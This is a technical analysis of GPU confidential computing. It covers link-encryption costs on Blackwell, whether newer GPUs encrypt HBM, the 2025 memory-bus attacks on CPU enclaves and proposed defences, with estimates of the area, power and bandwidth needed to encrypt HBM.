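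The RTX PRO 6000 and the B200 are both Blackwell GPUs, and NVIDIA supported both in the same software release. The RTX PRO 6000 encrypts the data on its memory wires, which run across the circuit board, while the B200, whose memory wires are inside the package, apparently doesn't. NVIDIA evidently considers the position of the wires important, since a GDDR card like the RTX PRO 6000 would fail the white paper's goal of stopping basic bus probes without encryption. But the B200 also has five times the memory bandwidth, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of attack difficulty from that of encryption overhead.

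### What encrypted links cost on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai found that Blackwell's slowdowns came from its links. A command from the CPU to start work on the GPU normally takes 3.5 microseconds, and the encrypted command channel adds about 12. A program that issues 180 of these commands for each step of text generation loses over 2 milliseconds per step.

Software can avoid most of this overhead. The standard version of SGLang, a program for serving language models, ran 34% to 39% slower in confidential mode, mainly because the GPU waited while each new token was copied to the CPU. With a patch that moves this copying to a separate thread, a different model ran less than 1% slower in most tests. A slowdown in confidential mode is therefore poor evidence about memory encryption unless the test separates these overheads.

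The slowdown from encrypting NVLink is harder to remove. Transfers between B200s lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data, and small writes took about four times as long. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for a common operation in which all the GPUs add up their results, but the difference between the two speeds they give, 185 and 156 GB/s, is about 16%.

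The effect on a whole program depends on how much the GPUs communicate. A language model generating long answers slowed by about 3% on eight B200s and by 1.5% on four. Training on eight GPUs took 11% to 13% longer in two configurations and 24% longer in a third that used 8-bit numbers. The third slowed more because its calculations were faster, so communication took up a larger share of the time.

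These are measurements of high-bandwidth encryption on a real GPU, but they don't carry over directly to HBM. A protected link has to send MACs with its data and keep two chips synchronized, and both may account for part of the loss. AES-XTS-style memory encryption sends no extra data.

The CPU link may become faster with Trusted I/O, which Nertney and Mandakolathur describe as a replacement for the bounce buffer. Hardware at both ends encrypts PCIe traffic, and the GPU can access the virtual machine's memory directly. Blackwell has the hardware for this, but Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for encrypted PCIe links in February 2026. Trusted I/O protects data on its way to the GPU but does not affect how the GPU stores it.

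### Rubin and MI455X

NVIDIA describes Rubin's security in broad terms. Its July 2026 post on the chip's architecture says that confidential computing with Trusted I/O is designed to secure data "at rest, in transit, and in use". The post discusses the HBM4 memory and its controllers at length but does not describe any encryption there. On its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, NVIDIA calls Rubin the third generation of its confidential computing and promises performance comparable to running without encryption. On its Vera Rubin platform page, the company says the protection extends across a full rack of 72 GPUs.

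None of this shows that Rubin encrypts its HBM. "In use" is the standard phrase for the data any TEE protects, including the H100's, which relies on access control. Encrypting HBM at full speed would be an engineering achievement worth advertising, but NVIDIA doesn't mention it in a detailed post on the memory system. This suggests that NVIDIA has kept the H100's approach, though it doesn't say so there.

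AMD's documents are more ambiguous about whether the MI455X encrypts its memory. AMD's white paper on CDNA 5, the GPU's architecture, says that it supports a TEE with Trusted I/O. It also describes an optional unit that encrypts traffic on the links between GPUs using AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. The section on HBM4 covers capacity, bandwidth and caches but doesn't mention encryption. A launch statement by AMD (2026) also lists encrypted links between GPUs but doesn't mention encrypted memory.

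However, a brochure by AMD (2026) lists "memory encryption" among the security features of Helios, the rack that holds 72 MI455X GPUs, without specifying which memory. The rack also contains 18 EPYC CPUs, each with 1 TB of DDR5, and AMD has offered memory encryption on EPYC processors for years. The brochure lists link encryption separately, so "memory encryption" doesn't refer to that. It more likely means the CPUs' memory, because AMD would hardly leave the first encrypted HBM on a large GPU out of its technical white paper. But the brochure would also be accurate if the MI455X encrypted its HBM.

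The table separates links from memory. An entry of "not described" means that the maker's documents discussed here don't mention encryption.

| GPU | Link to the CPU | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | encrypted | plaintext | HBM, plaintext according to NVIDIA |
| B200 | encrypted | encrypted | HBM, encryption not described |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | encrypted | one GPU per virtual machine at launch | GDDR7, encrypted |
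| Rubin | Trusted I/O | protection across the rack | HBM, encryption not described |
| MI455X | Trusted I/O | encryption optional | HBM, unclear because of the brochure |

The MI455X's links carry up to 3.6 TB/s, counting both directions. If its encryption units can keep up with that, they perform about 225 billion AES operations per second, more than twice what the RTX PRO 6000 needs to encrypt its memory. They also compute MACs, which simple memory encryption doesn't require. AMD has therefore already put high-throughput encryption hardware on a GPU with HBM, and used it on the links. The memory has about 6.5 times the links' bandwidth, so encrypting it would take roughly 1.5 trillion AES operations per second.

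## Attacks on CPU memory buses in 2025, and cheaper replay protection

AMD and Intel omitted counters and integrity trees from their memory encryption, which left two weaknesses on the memory bus. Writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext, and the processor does not detect when old ciphertext has been substituted for new. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploited these weaknesses on working servers, each using a bus probe placed between a memory module and its slot.

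| Attack | Memory | Protection it broke | Equipment cost | Weakness it used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | server SGX, SEV-SNP | under 50 euros | the processor accepts old ciphertext |
| WireTap | DDR4 | server SGX | up to about $1,000 | equal data gives equal ciphertext |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | under $1,000 | equal data gives equal ciphertext |

### Battering RAM puts old ciphertext back

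Battering RAM grew out of *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025), an attack that cost about $10 and needed only brief access to a memory module. BadRAM made two addresses point to the same memory location, so software could reach a protected virtual machine's data through an address the processor did not guard. AMD added a firmware check for such aliases; Intel's server SGX and TDX already had one.

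The check runs when the machine starts, so it misses the aliases that Battering RAM creates later. In the bank example, the attacker's software copies Monday's ciphertext through the alias and writes it back on Tuesday, and the processor decrypts it to 900. An attacker who can redirect addresses therefore doesn't need expensive equipment that records and replays signals at full speed. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, says the probe costs less than 50 euros.

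Server SGX fared worse than SEV-SNP because it encrypts all enclaves with one key. The attackers could make the processor decrypt a victim's old ciphertext inside their own enclave. SEV-SNP prevents this by giving each virtual machine its own key, but the attack still undermined its attestation. Gueron had warned in 2016 that memory without replay protection carried this danger.

### WireTap and TEE.fail only listen

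WireTap and TEE.fail use ciphertext dictionaries, which Intel now acknowledges as a weakness of AES-XTS, and don't alter any data on the memory bus. Code that computes digital signatures is vulnerable because it often handles data that can take only a few values, depending on the bits of the secret signing key.

WireTap used this to extract an SGX attestation key from a machine that still had fully trusted status, SecurityWeek reports. A processor uses its attestation key to sign a statement that a particular program is running in a genuine enclave. Anyone who holds the key can sign the same statement about a program running without protection.

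The WireTap researchers suggested faster memory buses as one defence. Within weeks, an overlapping team showed that moving from DDR4 to DDR5 was not enough. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) observed DDR5 traffic with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. An earlier team had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, but a TEE is supposed to withstand a malicious operating system.

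Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that gives a fifth-generation Xeon its authority to attest, which let them forge reports for both SGX and TDX. They also attacked an AMD Zen 5 EPYC, which can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor. This feature stops malicious software from watching for repeated values, but the same ciphertext still crosses the memory bus. The team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was written to take the same time whatever the key, but this didn't prevent the attack because the leak came from the values rather than the timing.

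Protecting attestation keys better would not have been enough either. Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of about $57 million, gives every server the same master key and relies on SGX to hide it. Chuang and colleagues read a private key directly from one server's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

### A forged CPU report and a borrowed GPU

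These attacks also affect GPUs, even when nobody has tapped the GPU's own memory. Suppose a customer wants to run a language model on a rented H100 in confidential mode. Before sending any data, the customer asks for two signed reports. The CPU's report identifies the software in the virtual machine and confirms that a TEE protects it. The GPU's report confirms that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA device in confidential mode. The customer trusts the software in the virtual machine to check the GPU and to keep the keys for the encrypted link between them.

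An attacker with a stolen CPU key can run this software in an ordinary virtual machine, sign a report claiming that it is protected, and present a GPU report from another computer. Chuang and colleagues did this with dstack, a toolkit for running applications under TDX, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without any TEE protection. A deceived customer would send prompts and model weights to a machine whose owner can read them.

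Encrypting HBM would not have prevented this attack, because it works even if the data never reaches a GPU in confidential mode. A cloud customer's trust in the GPU depends on both the CPU's memory encryption and the GPU's defences, and in 2025 the CPU's memory encryption was the weaker of the two.

### The vendors change nothing, and customers check locations

Intel (2025) replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. The company named the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as the DDR5 processors concerned. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies had excluded such attacks in their documents years earlier.

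Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that attackers with physical access are the people secure enclaves are meant to stop. The vendors' documents don't support that claim for current server TEEs, but many customers have evidently assumed it. Chuang and colleagues point out that blockchain projects often let anyone join with a machine at home, as long as it presents a valid attestation. These projects use TEEs to avoid trusting the machine's operator, but the vendors rely on that operator to keep the machine physically secure.

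According to SecurityWeek's report on Battering RAM, Intel noted that TME-MK on some Xeons can provide additional protection against the attack. The useful setting is cryptographic integrity, which stores a MAC with each block. If the attacker's software writes old ciphertext back through an alias, the processor computes a new MAC for that write, and the victim's next read fails the check. But without a counter, the MAC can't detect that a probe has diverted a write to another address, because the old block and its valid MAC stay in place. The MAC also doesn't protect against eavesdropping.

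Existing processors can't be fully fixed. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* still described waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic, and attributed both Battering RAM and TEE.fail mainly to deterministic encryption. Deterministic encryption fully explains TEE.fail but only partly explains Battering RAM. Counters alone would hide repeated values but not prevent replay, which is why the original SGX also needed its integrity tree.

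After the disclosure, some blockchain projects instead changed their policies, and began to check where a machine is or to accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying a virtual machine's attestation to a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* would have organisations vouch for machines across different makes of TEE. These checks keep out hobbyists with a server at home, but they again require trusting the operator, which many of these projects had adopted TEEs to avoid.

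### SecDDR gives the memory module a counter

SecDDR, by Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues, protects DDR memory the way Intel protects the links between its processors, by keeping a count of messages at both ends. This requires a small amount of added logic on the memory module.

The processor computes a MAC over each block's data and address, and keeps it in the error-correction storage, as TDX does. While the MAC crosses the wires, a mask covers it:

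MAC on the wires = MAC ⊕ AES(link key, count)

The processor and the module each keep a copy of the count and increment it at every transaction. On a write, the module removes the mask and stores the plain MAC. On a read, it applies a new mask, which the processor removes before checking the MAC. The count is never stored with the data, so the design adds no metadata traffic of its own.

Suppose the attacker recorded Monday's balance during transaction 500 and sends it to the processor on Tuesday, during transaction 731. The processor removes the mask for 731 from a MAC that carries the mask for 500, gets a wrong tag and rejects the block. The attacker can't replace the old mask with a current one without the link key.

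Diverted writes need a separate defence. DDR modules can already check each write for transmission errors with a short checksum, and SecDDR extends this checksum to cover the address and masks the checksum as well. If a probe changes the address, the module detects the mismatch before it stores anything. If the probe drops the write, the module's count falls behind the processor's, and every later read fails. Reads also fail if someone removes a module, preserves its contents and puts it back later, unless the two 64-bit counts happen to match.

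Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues simulated a four-core processor with one DDR4 channel. With AES-XTS, SecDDR ran within 1% of the speed of encryption alone, and the loss came mainly from the extra time each write needs for its checksum. With counter mode, it ran within 3% of counter-mode encryption alone. A conventional hash tree over the MACs, which would also work with AES-XTS, was 38.8% slower than their baseline, which protected memory with a more compact tree.

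In return, the processor must trust part of the module. The new logic goes into the error-correction chips, one or two per rank. It would add less than 1.5 mm² to each of these chips and less than 5% to the module's power. The chips' maker has to build in a secret key and certify it, so that the processor can tell a genuine chip from an attacker's. The other DRAM chips need not be trusted, because any change they make to the data causes a MAC mismatch.

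SecDDR would stop the replays behind Battering RAM, but its faster version, which uses AES-XTS, would not stop TEE.fail. That version masks only the MAC, so writing the same data to the same address still produces the same ciphertext. The counter-mode version hides repeated values and protects the stored counters with the same MACs, but fetching those counters made it about 8% slower than the AES-XTS version in these simulations.

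### Toleo keeps the version numbers somewhere safe

*Toleo* (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024) keeps data and MACs in unmodified ordinary memory modules and moves the version numbers to a separate "smart memory" device. This device combines DRAM with its own logic in a package that the design assumes nobody can open. An encrypted and authenticated CXL link connects it to the processor. Since an attacker can't alter the version numbers, they don't need a tree to protect them.

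Dropping the tree also makes the version numbers easier to compress. Blocks in one page often receive similar numbers of writes, so Toleo stores much of this information once per page and shrinks the version numbers by a factor of 240. It can also use shorter numbers than a design that exposes them, because an attacker can't read them. One 168 GB device can cover 28 TB of memory, an overhead of 0.6%, and Dong and colleagues report a negligible slowdown in simulation.

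That figure depends on the processor finding most version numbers in its own caches, since each miss requires an access over the CXL link. Toleo also relies on trust in a sealed package and its maker instead of a mathematical structure. NVIDIA makes the same judgement about HBM, but for a much larger amount of data.

### Two designs that protect less than they seem to

*Counter-light Memory Encryption* (Wang, Kotra and colleagues, 2024) combines AES-XTS with counter mode to reduce the delay that AES-XTS adds to reads. According to Geng and colleagues, the design uses SGX-style protection for rarely accessed data and AES-XTS for frequently accessed data, and adds about 2% overhead on graph programs.

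No memory component has to be trusted. But Geng and colleagues object that an attacker can replay any block encrypted with AES-XTS, and the attacker can also watch the block for repeated values. An eavesdropper has the most values to compare when data is used frequently, so Counter-light Encryption is better seen as a way to speed up memory encryption than as a replacement for the tree.

Secure Scattered Memory, the design by Geng and colleagues, stores data in memory as points on a polynomial's curve instead of encrypting it with AES. The polynomial's coefficients are the eight 8-byte words of a block and a secret seed kept on the chip. Any ten of the points, called shares, are enough to recover the data, while fewer reveal nothing. If someone has altered a share, the recovered seed is wrong. After every write, the processor generates new shares, puts them in a new location and records it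 in a mapping table. Restoring old shares to their old location doesn't help an attacker, because the processor no longer reads from that location.

In simulation, the scheme was 10% slower than AES-XTS on average. It was 12.5% faster than Morphable Counters on machine-learning programs and 43% faster on graph programs. It needs a lot of space, since it stores 64 bytes of data as ten 9-byte shares, which take 90 bytes.

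The design's security is doubtful. Geng and colleagues say that the mapping table is stored unprotected in DRAM. An attacker with access to the memory bus could restore Monday's table entry along with Monday's shares, and if the seed had not changed since then, the old balance would pass the check. Protecting the table would require something like the tree that the design was supposed to eliminate. Elsewhere the paper describes the mapping as never leaving the chip, which would solve the problem, but a table covering a whole server's memory wouldn't fit on the chip.

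Secrecy is also weaker than claimed. The processor fetches 56 shares at once, of which ten belong to the requested block. Geng and colleagues calculate a 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of picking the right ten at random, or one in 36 billion, but an attacker who has recorded the shares can try every combination on a computer. Their claim of security equal to 256-bit AES assumes that the attacker must search all of memory, but someone watching the bus sees which shares the processor fetches together.

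### Which of these could protect HBM?

None of the three attacks reached HBM, which has no slot for a probe. De Meulemeester and Wilke list two principled defences against attacks like theirs. One is strong cryptography, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. The other is highly integrated memory, which they say is inflexible and limited in size. The second defence supports NVIDIA's decision to rely on the package. But the assumed cost of tapping a server's memory bus turned out to be more than a hundred times too high, and nobody in this debate has published an estimate for HBM.

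If a GPU maker wanted replay protection for HBM, Counter-light Encryption would bring little benefit, because it saves latency, which GPUs mostly hide by switching threads. Secure Scattered Memory would be far worse, because it fetches eight memory blocks whenever the needed shares aren't cached. In its simulations, total memory traffic reached several times the data the program needed, and GPU programs often have little bandwidth to spare.

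Toleo needs a safe place to store version numbers. At its ratio of 0.6%, a Rubin GPU with 288 GB of HBM would need about 1.7 GB of version numbers, which is too much for on-chip memory. A separate device would have to store them and supply them fast enough for HBM. The idea works better with HBM as the safe place, as in LÆGIS, which uses it to store counters for data that the GPU keeps in CPU memory.

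An authenticated link is the best fit for HBM. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues compare SecDDR with InvisiMem, a 2017 design for the Hybrid Memory Cube, a discontinued type of stacked memory with a logic layer under its DRAM. InvisiMem used that layer to encrypt and authenticate everything that passed between the processor and the cube, including addresses, so it needed no integrity tree. This is impractical on a DDR module because each block is spread over many chips, and no single chip receives enough of it to check a MAC. An HBM stack, like the cube, has a base die that all its data passes through.

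If the GPU and the base die both kept counters, they could also encrypt the data differently for each transfer. Repeated values would then look different on the interposer wires, and the GPU would not have to store a version number for every block. Each of the MI455X's 384 channels would need matching hardware in the GPU and the stack, and memory makers would have to agree on a standard for it.

With an authenticated link, the GPU would also have to trust the memory stack. The link would therefore not be enough for Abdullah and colleagues, who want GPU makers to be able to buy memory from companies they don't trust. NVIDIA already trusts the wires inside the package, so it wouldn't need the link. An authenticated link would suit a GPU maker that trusts its memory supplier but thinks an attacker could reach the interposer.

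## What encrypting current HBM would cost in area, power, latency and bandwidth

An authenticated link would need new hardware inside the memory stack, but plain AES-XTS would work with ordinary HBM because a GPU maker could put all the engines on the GPU die. NVIDIA's Rubin, with 288 GB of HBM4 at 19.2 TB/s, would need about 600 AES engines. They would probably take up around 1% of its silicon and, at full load, use 1% to 2% of its power. MACs and counters would also use up some of the memory and bandwidth that customers pay for.

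### Six hundred engines

An AES engine pipelined with one stage per round can accept a new 16-byte block every cycle. At 2 GHz it handles 32 GB/s, so matching Rubin's 19.2 TB/s would take 600 engines. For comparison, Semiconductor Engineering's *A Practical Approach To Inline Memory Encryption And Confidential Computing* gives 25 GB/s as a typical requirement for LPDDR5, the memory used in phones and laptops, and Rubin's bandwidth is 768 times that.

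The figure of 600 engines applies if the GPU encrypts everything, the engines must keep up with the peak rate, and each engine can both encrypt and decrypt. Reads and writes share the same wires, so the 19.2 TB/s covers both.

One reason the number of engines rises is that memory is divided into channels. NVIDIA uses stacks of twelve DRAM dies. With the usual 24-gigabit dies, each stack holds 36 GB, so Rubin's 288 GB takes eight stacks. At 32 channels per stack, Rubin has 256 channels of 75 GB/s, and each needs 2.3 engines. If channels don't share engines, each must have three, or 768 in total, although these could run at 1.6 GHz.

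AES-XTS also needs one more AES operation per access to calculate its masks. The data itself takes eight operations when a GPU reads a whole 128-byte line and two when it reads a single 32-byte sector. The extra operation therefore raises the total from 600 engines to 675 for whole lines and 900 for single sectors, or somewhere in between for a mix.

A 2 GHz clock is a modest assumption. The engine that Mathew and colleagues built in a 45 nm process in 2011 has circuitry for two rounds, so each 16-byte block goes through it five times. To reach the measured 53 gigabits per second, it must have run at about 2.1 GHz. Five copies connected in series would make one of the 600 engines.

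A GPU maker could also buy the engines. Synopsys, which sells ready-made circuit blocks to chip companies, offers an AES-XTS core that takes 16 bytes per cycle at 1 GHz. The largest core in Synopsys' *Memory Security and Ultra High-Performance AES-XTS Encryption/Decryption* takes 512 bytes per cycle and exceeds 4 terabits per second. Five could serve one of Rubin's stacks, so 40 would serve the whole GPU. Synopsys offers the core for HBM controllers as well as DDR5, which suggests that at least some customers have asked for encrypted HBM.

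### How much of the die

Companies rarely publish the area of AES engines built in current GPU processes, so an estimate has to start from older chips. The two-round circuit by Mathew and colleagues occupies 0.052 mm² in a 45 nm process. An engine made of five copies would take 0.26 mm², and 600 engines would take 156 mm².

Large 45 nm chips had a few million transistors per square millimetre. Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies, each close to the largest size that chip-making equipment can print. Wccftech reported a research firm's forecast of 728 mm² per die, which gives about 230 million transistors per square millimetre, more than fifty times the 45 nm density. An AES engine would shrink by less than that, because tightly packed cache cells raise a GPU's average density and Intel's engineers had already carefully optimised the 45 nm layout. A shrink of 10 to 40 times seems a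 safer assumption. The engines would then take 4 to 16 mm², or 0.3% to 1.1% of the area of Rubin's two dies.

A cautious designer would want more than this. A 256-bit key requires 14 rounds instead of 10, and so 40% more circuitry. Masks add as much as 50%. An attacker with physical access might also try to recover the key by measuring the chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions. *A 7-Gbps SCA-Resistant Multiplicative-Masked AES Engine in Intel 4 CMOS* (2022) describes an engine that resists these side-channel attacks (SCA). In tests, an attacker needed at least 34,000 times as many measurements as with an unprotected engine. The protection increased the area by 65% and reduced performance by 4%. Together, these additions raise the upper estimate for Rubin from 16 to about 54 mm², or 3.7% of the silicon.

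Area estimates based on older engines are much larger. The comparison by Zuo and colleagues includes three that handle 8, 16 and 19 GB/s and occupy 1.4, 6.3 and 6.6 mm². Enough copies of these for Rubin would cover between 3,400 and 7,600 mm², several times the area of the whole GPU. These figures are not adjusted for newer processes, and the circuits were designed for different purposes. But a designer who relied on them would reasonably dismiss the idea, as Zuo and colleagues did for a GPU with less than a hundredth of Rubin's bandwidth.

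### Power

At 19.2 TB/s, Rubin moves 153.6 trillion bits per second, so every picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) that the engines use per bit adds 154 watts. The 2011 engine drew 125 milliwatts at 53 gigabits per second, or 2.4 picojoules per bit. Encrypting Rubin's memory with it would take 362 watts.

Mathew and colleagues also reported a best efficiency of 0.45 picojoules per bit, which would cut the total to 70 watts. Their engine evidently reaches that efficiency only at a low supply voltage. At 0.32 volts, where it is nearly as efficient, it runs at 800 megabits per second, so Rubin would need 192,000 copies.

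A modern process lowers the energy by running at a lower voltage and by using shorter wires and smaller transistors, which hold less charge. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 1.1 volts to an assumed 0.7 volts reduces it to about 0.96 picojoules per bit. If the circuit's area also shrinks by 10 to 40 times, its lengths shrink by the square root of that, or 3.2 to 6.3 times, and the energy falls roughly in proportion to the lengths. The result is 0.15 to 0.30 picojoules per bit, or 23 to 46 watts for Rubin.

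The forecast reported by Wccftech puts the whole GPU at 2,200 watts, including 75 watts for each HBM4 stack at 2 TB/s. By those figures, the memory uses about 4.7 picojoules per bit delivered, and encryption would add 3% to 6% to that energy.

The table repeats the calculation for the H100 and for the RTX PRO 6000, the GDDR7 card that NVIDIA says encrypts its memory. It assumes about 800 mm² and 700 watts for the H100 and about 750 mm² and 600 watts for the RTX PRO 6000. All figures are for 128-bit AES without masks or side-channel protection.

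| GPU | Engines at 2 GHz | Area | Share of die | Power at peak bandwidth | Share of total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 50 | 0.3–1.3 mm² | under 0.2% | 2–4 W | 0.3–0.6% |
| H100 SXM | 105 | 0.7–2.7 mm² | 0.1–0.3% | 4–8 W | 0.6–1.2% |
| Rubin | 600 | 4–16 mm² | 0.3–1.1% | 23–46 W | 1.1–2.1% |

Encryption would take up about six times as large a share of Rubin's silicon as of the RTX PRO 6000's. HBM therefore does make encryption harder, but the increase is from a very low level. With 256-bit keys and the most frequent masks, Rubin's upper power estimate would double to about 97 watts, or 4.4% of its total power. The encryption engines would draw this much only while a program used all of the memory's bandwidth.

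### Where an estimate of 11% comes from

Petrie and Aarne (2025) give a much higher figure in *Part II*, a report on hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips. They estimate that encrypting all of an H100's HBM traffic would take about 11% of the chip's power.

They counted operations. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they rounded to 50. Their scheme, AES-GCM, also authenticates the data, and they allowed half as much again for that, making 75 operations per byte. They then multiplied by 3 TB/s and divided by the 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations that an H100 can perform each second:

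75 × 3 × 10¹² ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11%

The same method gave about 3% for encrypting NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. Petrie and Aarne called these order-of-magnitude estimates and noted that dedicated hardware might do better.

The calculation counts one step of AES as one 8-bit operation on the GPU. That is too optimistic for software running on the GPU's cores, which the paper mentions as a possibility. The H100 reaches 1,980 trillion operations per second only in its tensor cores, which multiply matrices and can't substitute or rearrange bytes. Other parts of the chip would have to do most of the work at a far lower rate.

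The assumption is too pessimistic for a dedicated circuit. One of the four steps in a round moves bytes to new positions, which a circuit does by routing wires, and another is a single exclusive-or per bit. Both need far less circuitry than an 8-bit multiplier.

Without authentication, which AES-XTS doesn't provide, the estimate falls from 11% to 7.6%, or about 53 watts on a 700-watt H100. The 45 nm engine would draw a similar 57 watts at 3 TB/s with a 128-bit key, so the 11% estimate is reasonable for silicon from 2011. In a current process, 256-bit encryption should take 5 to 10 watts, or about 1% of the H100's power.

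The method would also give a lower percentage for Rubin, whose 8-bit arithmetic has grown faster than its memory bandwidth. At the 17.5 petaflops NVIDIA lists for dense 8-bit training, the same 75 operations per byte come to 8%.

### A few nanoseconds on a long wait

An AES-XTS pipeline running one round per cycle at 2 GHz delays each read by 5 nanoseconds with a 128-bit key or 7 with a 256-bit key, plus a cycle or two to apply the masks. Synopsys lists latencies as low as 4 cycles, though fitting several rounds into each cycle probably requires a slower clock. The engines in Zuo and colleagues' comparison take from 10 to 152 cycles, so a design optimized only for throughput could have a much longer delay.

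A read from GPU memory usually takes several hundred nanoseconds in any case. An extra 7 nanoseconds is 2% of a 350-nanosecond read.

To keep the memory busy despite the 7-nanosecond delay, the GPU must have more reads under way. At 19.2 TB/s, that means another 134 KB of data in flight, or about 600 bytes for each of Rubin's 224 cores, which five more waiting groups of threads per core would cover. The extra data per core is nearly the same as in Yuan and colleagues' simulation of a Volta GPU, where direct encryption with a 40-cycle delay at 850 MHz reduced performance by 1.3% on average. Rubin has 22 times the bandwidth of that Volta, but it also has more cores, and a modern AES pipeline has a much shorter delay.

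Small writes are a separate problem because AES works on 16-byte blocks. If a program changes only four bytes, the hardware has to read and decrypt the whole block, change it and encrypt it again. Semiconductor Engineering lists small writes, along with the ordering of reads and writes to the same data, among the details designers have to handle. GPUs with error correction already have this problem with small writes, because their check bits also cover groups of bytes.

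MACs add little delay as long as they arrive with the data. A 128-byte line takes 1.7 nanoseconds to arrive over one channel, so waiting for the whole line before checking it hardly matters. A counter that isn't on the chip adds more delay, because AES can't begin until the counter arrives.

### Three levels of protection

AES-XTS alone stores no extra data in memory, so all 288 GB of capacity and 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth remain available. It would have the same weaknesses as on CPUs, including the repeated ciphertexts that TEE.fail exploited.

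A MAC for each piece of data detects changes. If the MACs fit into spare error-correction bits, as with Intel's TDX, they use no extra capacity or bandwidth. The room available depends on the stack and on how strong the error correction has to be. At the classic ratio of one check bit for every eight data bits, a 32-byte sector would have 32 check bits. A 28- or 29-bit MAC like Intel's would leave only three or four bits for correcting errors, which is far too few. A 16-bit MAC would leave half the check bits but give much weaker protection. One longer MAC for the whole 128-byte line would fit easily but slow down scattered reads.

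The alternative is to keep MACs in ordinary memory. At 8 bytes per line, they would take up 17 of Rubin's 288 GB, enough to hold the key-value cache for eight full-length conversations with the smallest Llama 2 model. They would also use 1.1 TB/s of bandwidth, more than an EPYC 9996 gets from its slower memory modules. Fetching them would take about 0.29 picojoules for each bit of data read, about as much as the upper estimate for AES.

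A third level adds replay protection through counters and a tree, which take little space compared with the MACs. With 128 counters in each 128-byte line, the counters for 288 GB of memory take 2.25 GB, and a Bonsai tree over them takes about 0.15 GB.

The table shows what would remain for data on Rubin. The bandwidth column is for a program that reads memory from start to finish, so the GPU fetches each piece of metadata only once.

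| Protection | Capacity left | Bandwidth left |
|---|---|---|
| AES-XTS alone | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| AES-XTS, MACs in spare error-correction bits | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| AES-XTS, 8-byte MAC per 512 bytes | 284 GB | 18.9 TB/s |
| AES-XTS, 8-byte MAC per 128 bytes | 271 GB | 18.1 TB/s |
| AES-XTS, 8-byte MAC per 32 bytes | 230 GB | 15.4 TB/s |
| Counters and tree, MACs in spare bits | 286 GB | 19.0 TB/s |
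| Counters and tree, 8-byte MAC per 128 bytes | 269 GB | 17.9 TB/s |
| Original SGX layout | 227 GB | 15.2 TB/s |

The percentages are the same for the other GPUs. Counters, an integrity tree and a MAC per line would leave an H100 with about 75 of its 80 GB of memory and 3.1 TB/s of bandwidth, and an RTX PRO 6000 with 90 of its 96 GB and 1.5 TB/s.

Generating text with a language model comes close to this favourable case. NVIDIA describes that phase as limited by the memory system, so 6% less bandwidth means roughly 6% fewer tokens per second. Most reads fetch weights, which can share one counter, so protecting them against replay adds almost no overhead beyond that of the MACs.

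Bandwidth drops sharply when a program reads single 32-byte sectors from random places and the metadata caches hold nothing useful. With one MAC per line, the GPU fetches 160 bytes to use 32, which leaves 3.8 TB/s of useful bandwidth. Fetching a sector of counters as well reduces this to 3.2 TB/s, before counting any tree nodes. In simulation, the best published designs lose only 2% to 10% on typical programs because they avoid most of these fetches.

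Metadata caches help but take up silicon. The first simulations by Yuan and colleagues gave each memory partition 6 KB of metadata cache, and the same amount for each of Rubin's 256 channels would total 1.5 MB. The largest caches they tried had 192 KB per partition, which would total 48 MB on Rubin, a quarter of the level-2 cache of AMD's MI455X. Later designs need much less, but the memory for metadata could still take more area than the AES engines.

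Checking only some of the data would also save bandwidth. Petrie and Aarne suggest verifying a pseudo-random sample of traffic when an accelerator can't authenticate all of it. A GPU that checked 1% of blocks would have a 99% chance of catching an attacker who altered 500 blocks, but only a 1% chance of catching an attacker who altered a single block, such as one holding a bank balance.

### Moving the engines into the memory stack

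NVIDIA has introduced NVHBM, a custom base die for HBM stacks that takes over the memory controller from the processor. NVIDIA promises up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than HBM4e, the planned successor to HBM4, with 15% lower memory power and up to 67% less area for the circuits that drive the connection and their supporting hardware. NVHBM is for companies that design their own accelerators around NVIDIA's links, but NVIDIA says its own future GPUs will use the same technology.

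The base die might seem a natural place for memory encryption, which usually sits beside the memory controller. Putting the engines there would free space on the GPU die. The base die could also fetch and check counters and MACs itself, keeping them inside the stack. That would save bandwidth if the DRAM layers could deliver more data than the link to the GPU carries.

But the GPU would then send plaintext across the silicon interposer, whose wires Volos and colleagues discussed when they decided to trust the package. Encryption in the base die would protect the DRAM layers above it, which are at least as hard to reach as those wires. It would hide data from someone who removed a stack and managed to read it, and it would help a GPU maker that trusts the base die but not the DRAM supplier. With MACs, it would also detect bits flipped by Rowhammer. It would not protect against a tap on the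 interposer. A narrower link might make such a tap slightly easier, since an attacker would need fewer contacts to capture everything, although each wire would carry a faster signal.

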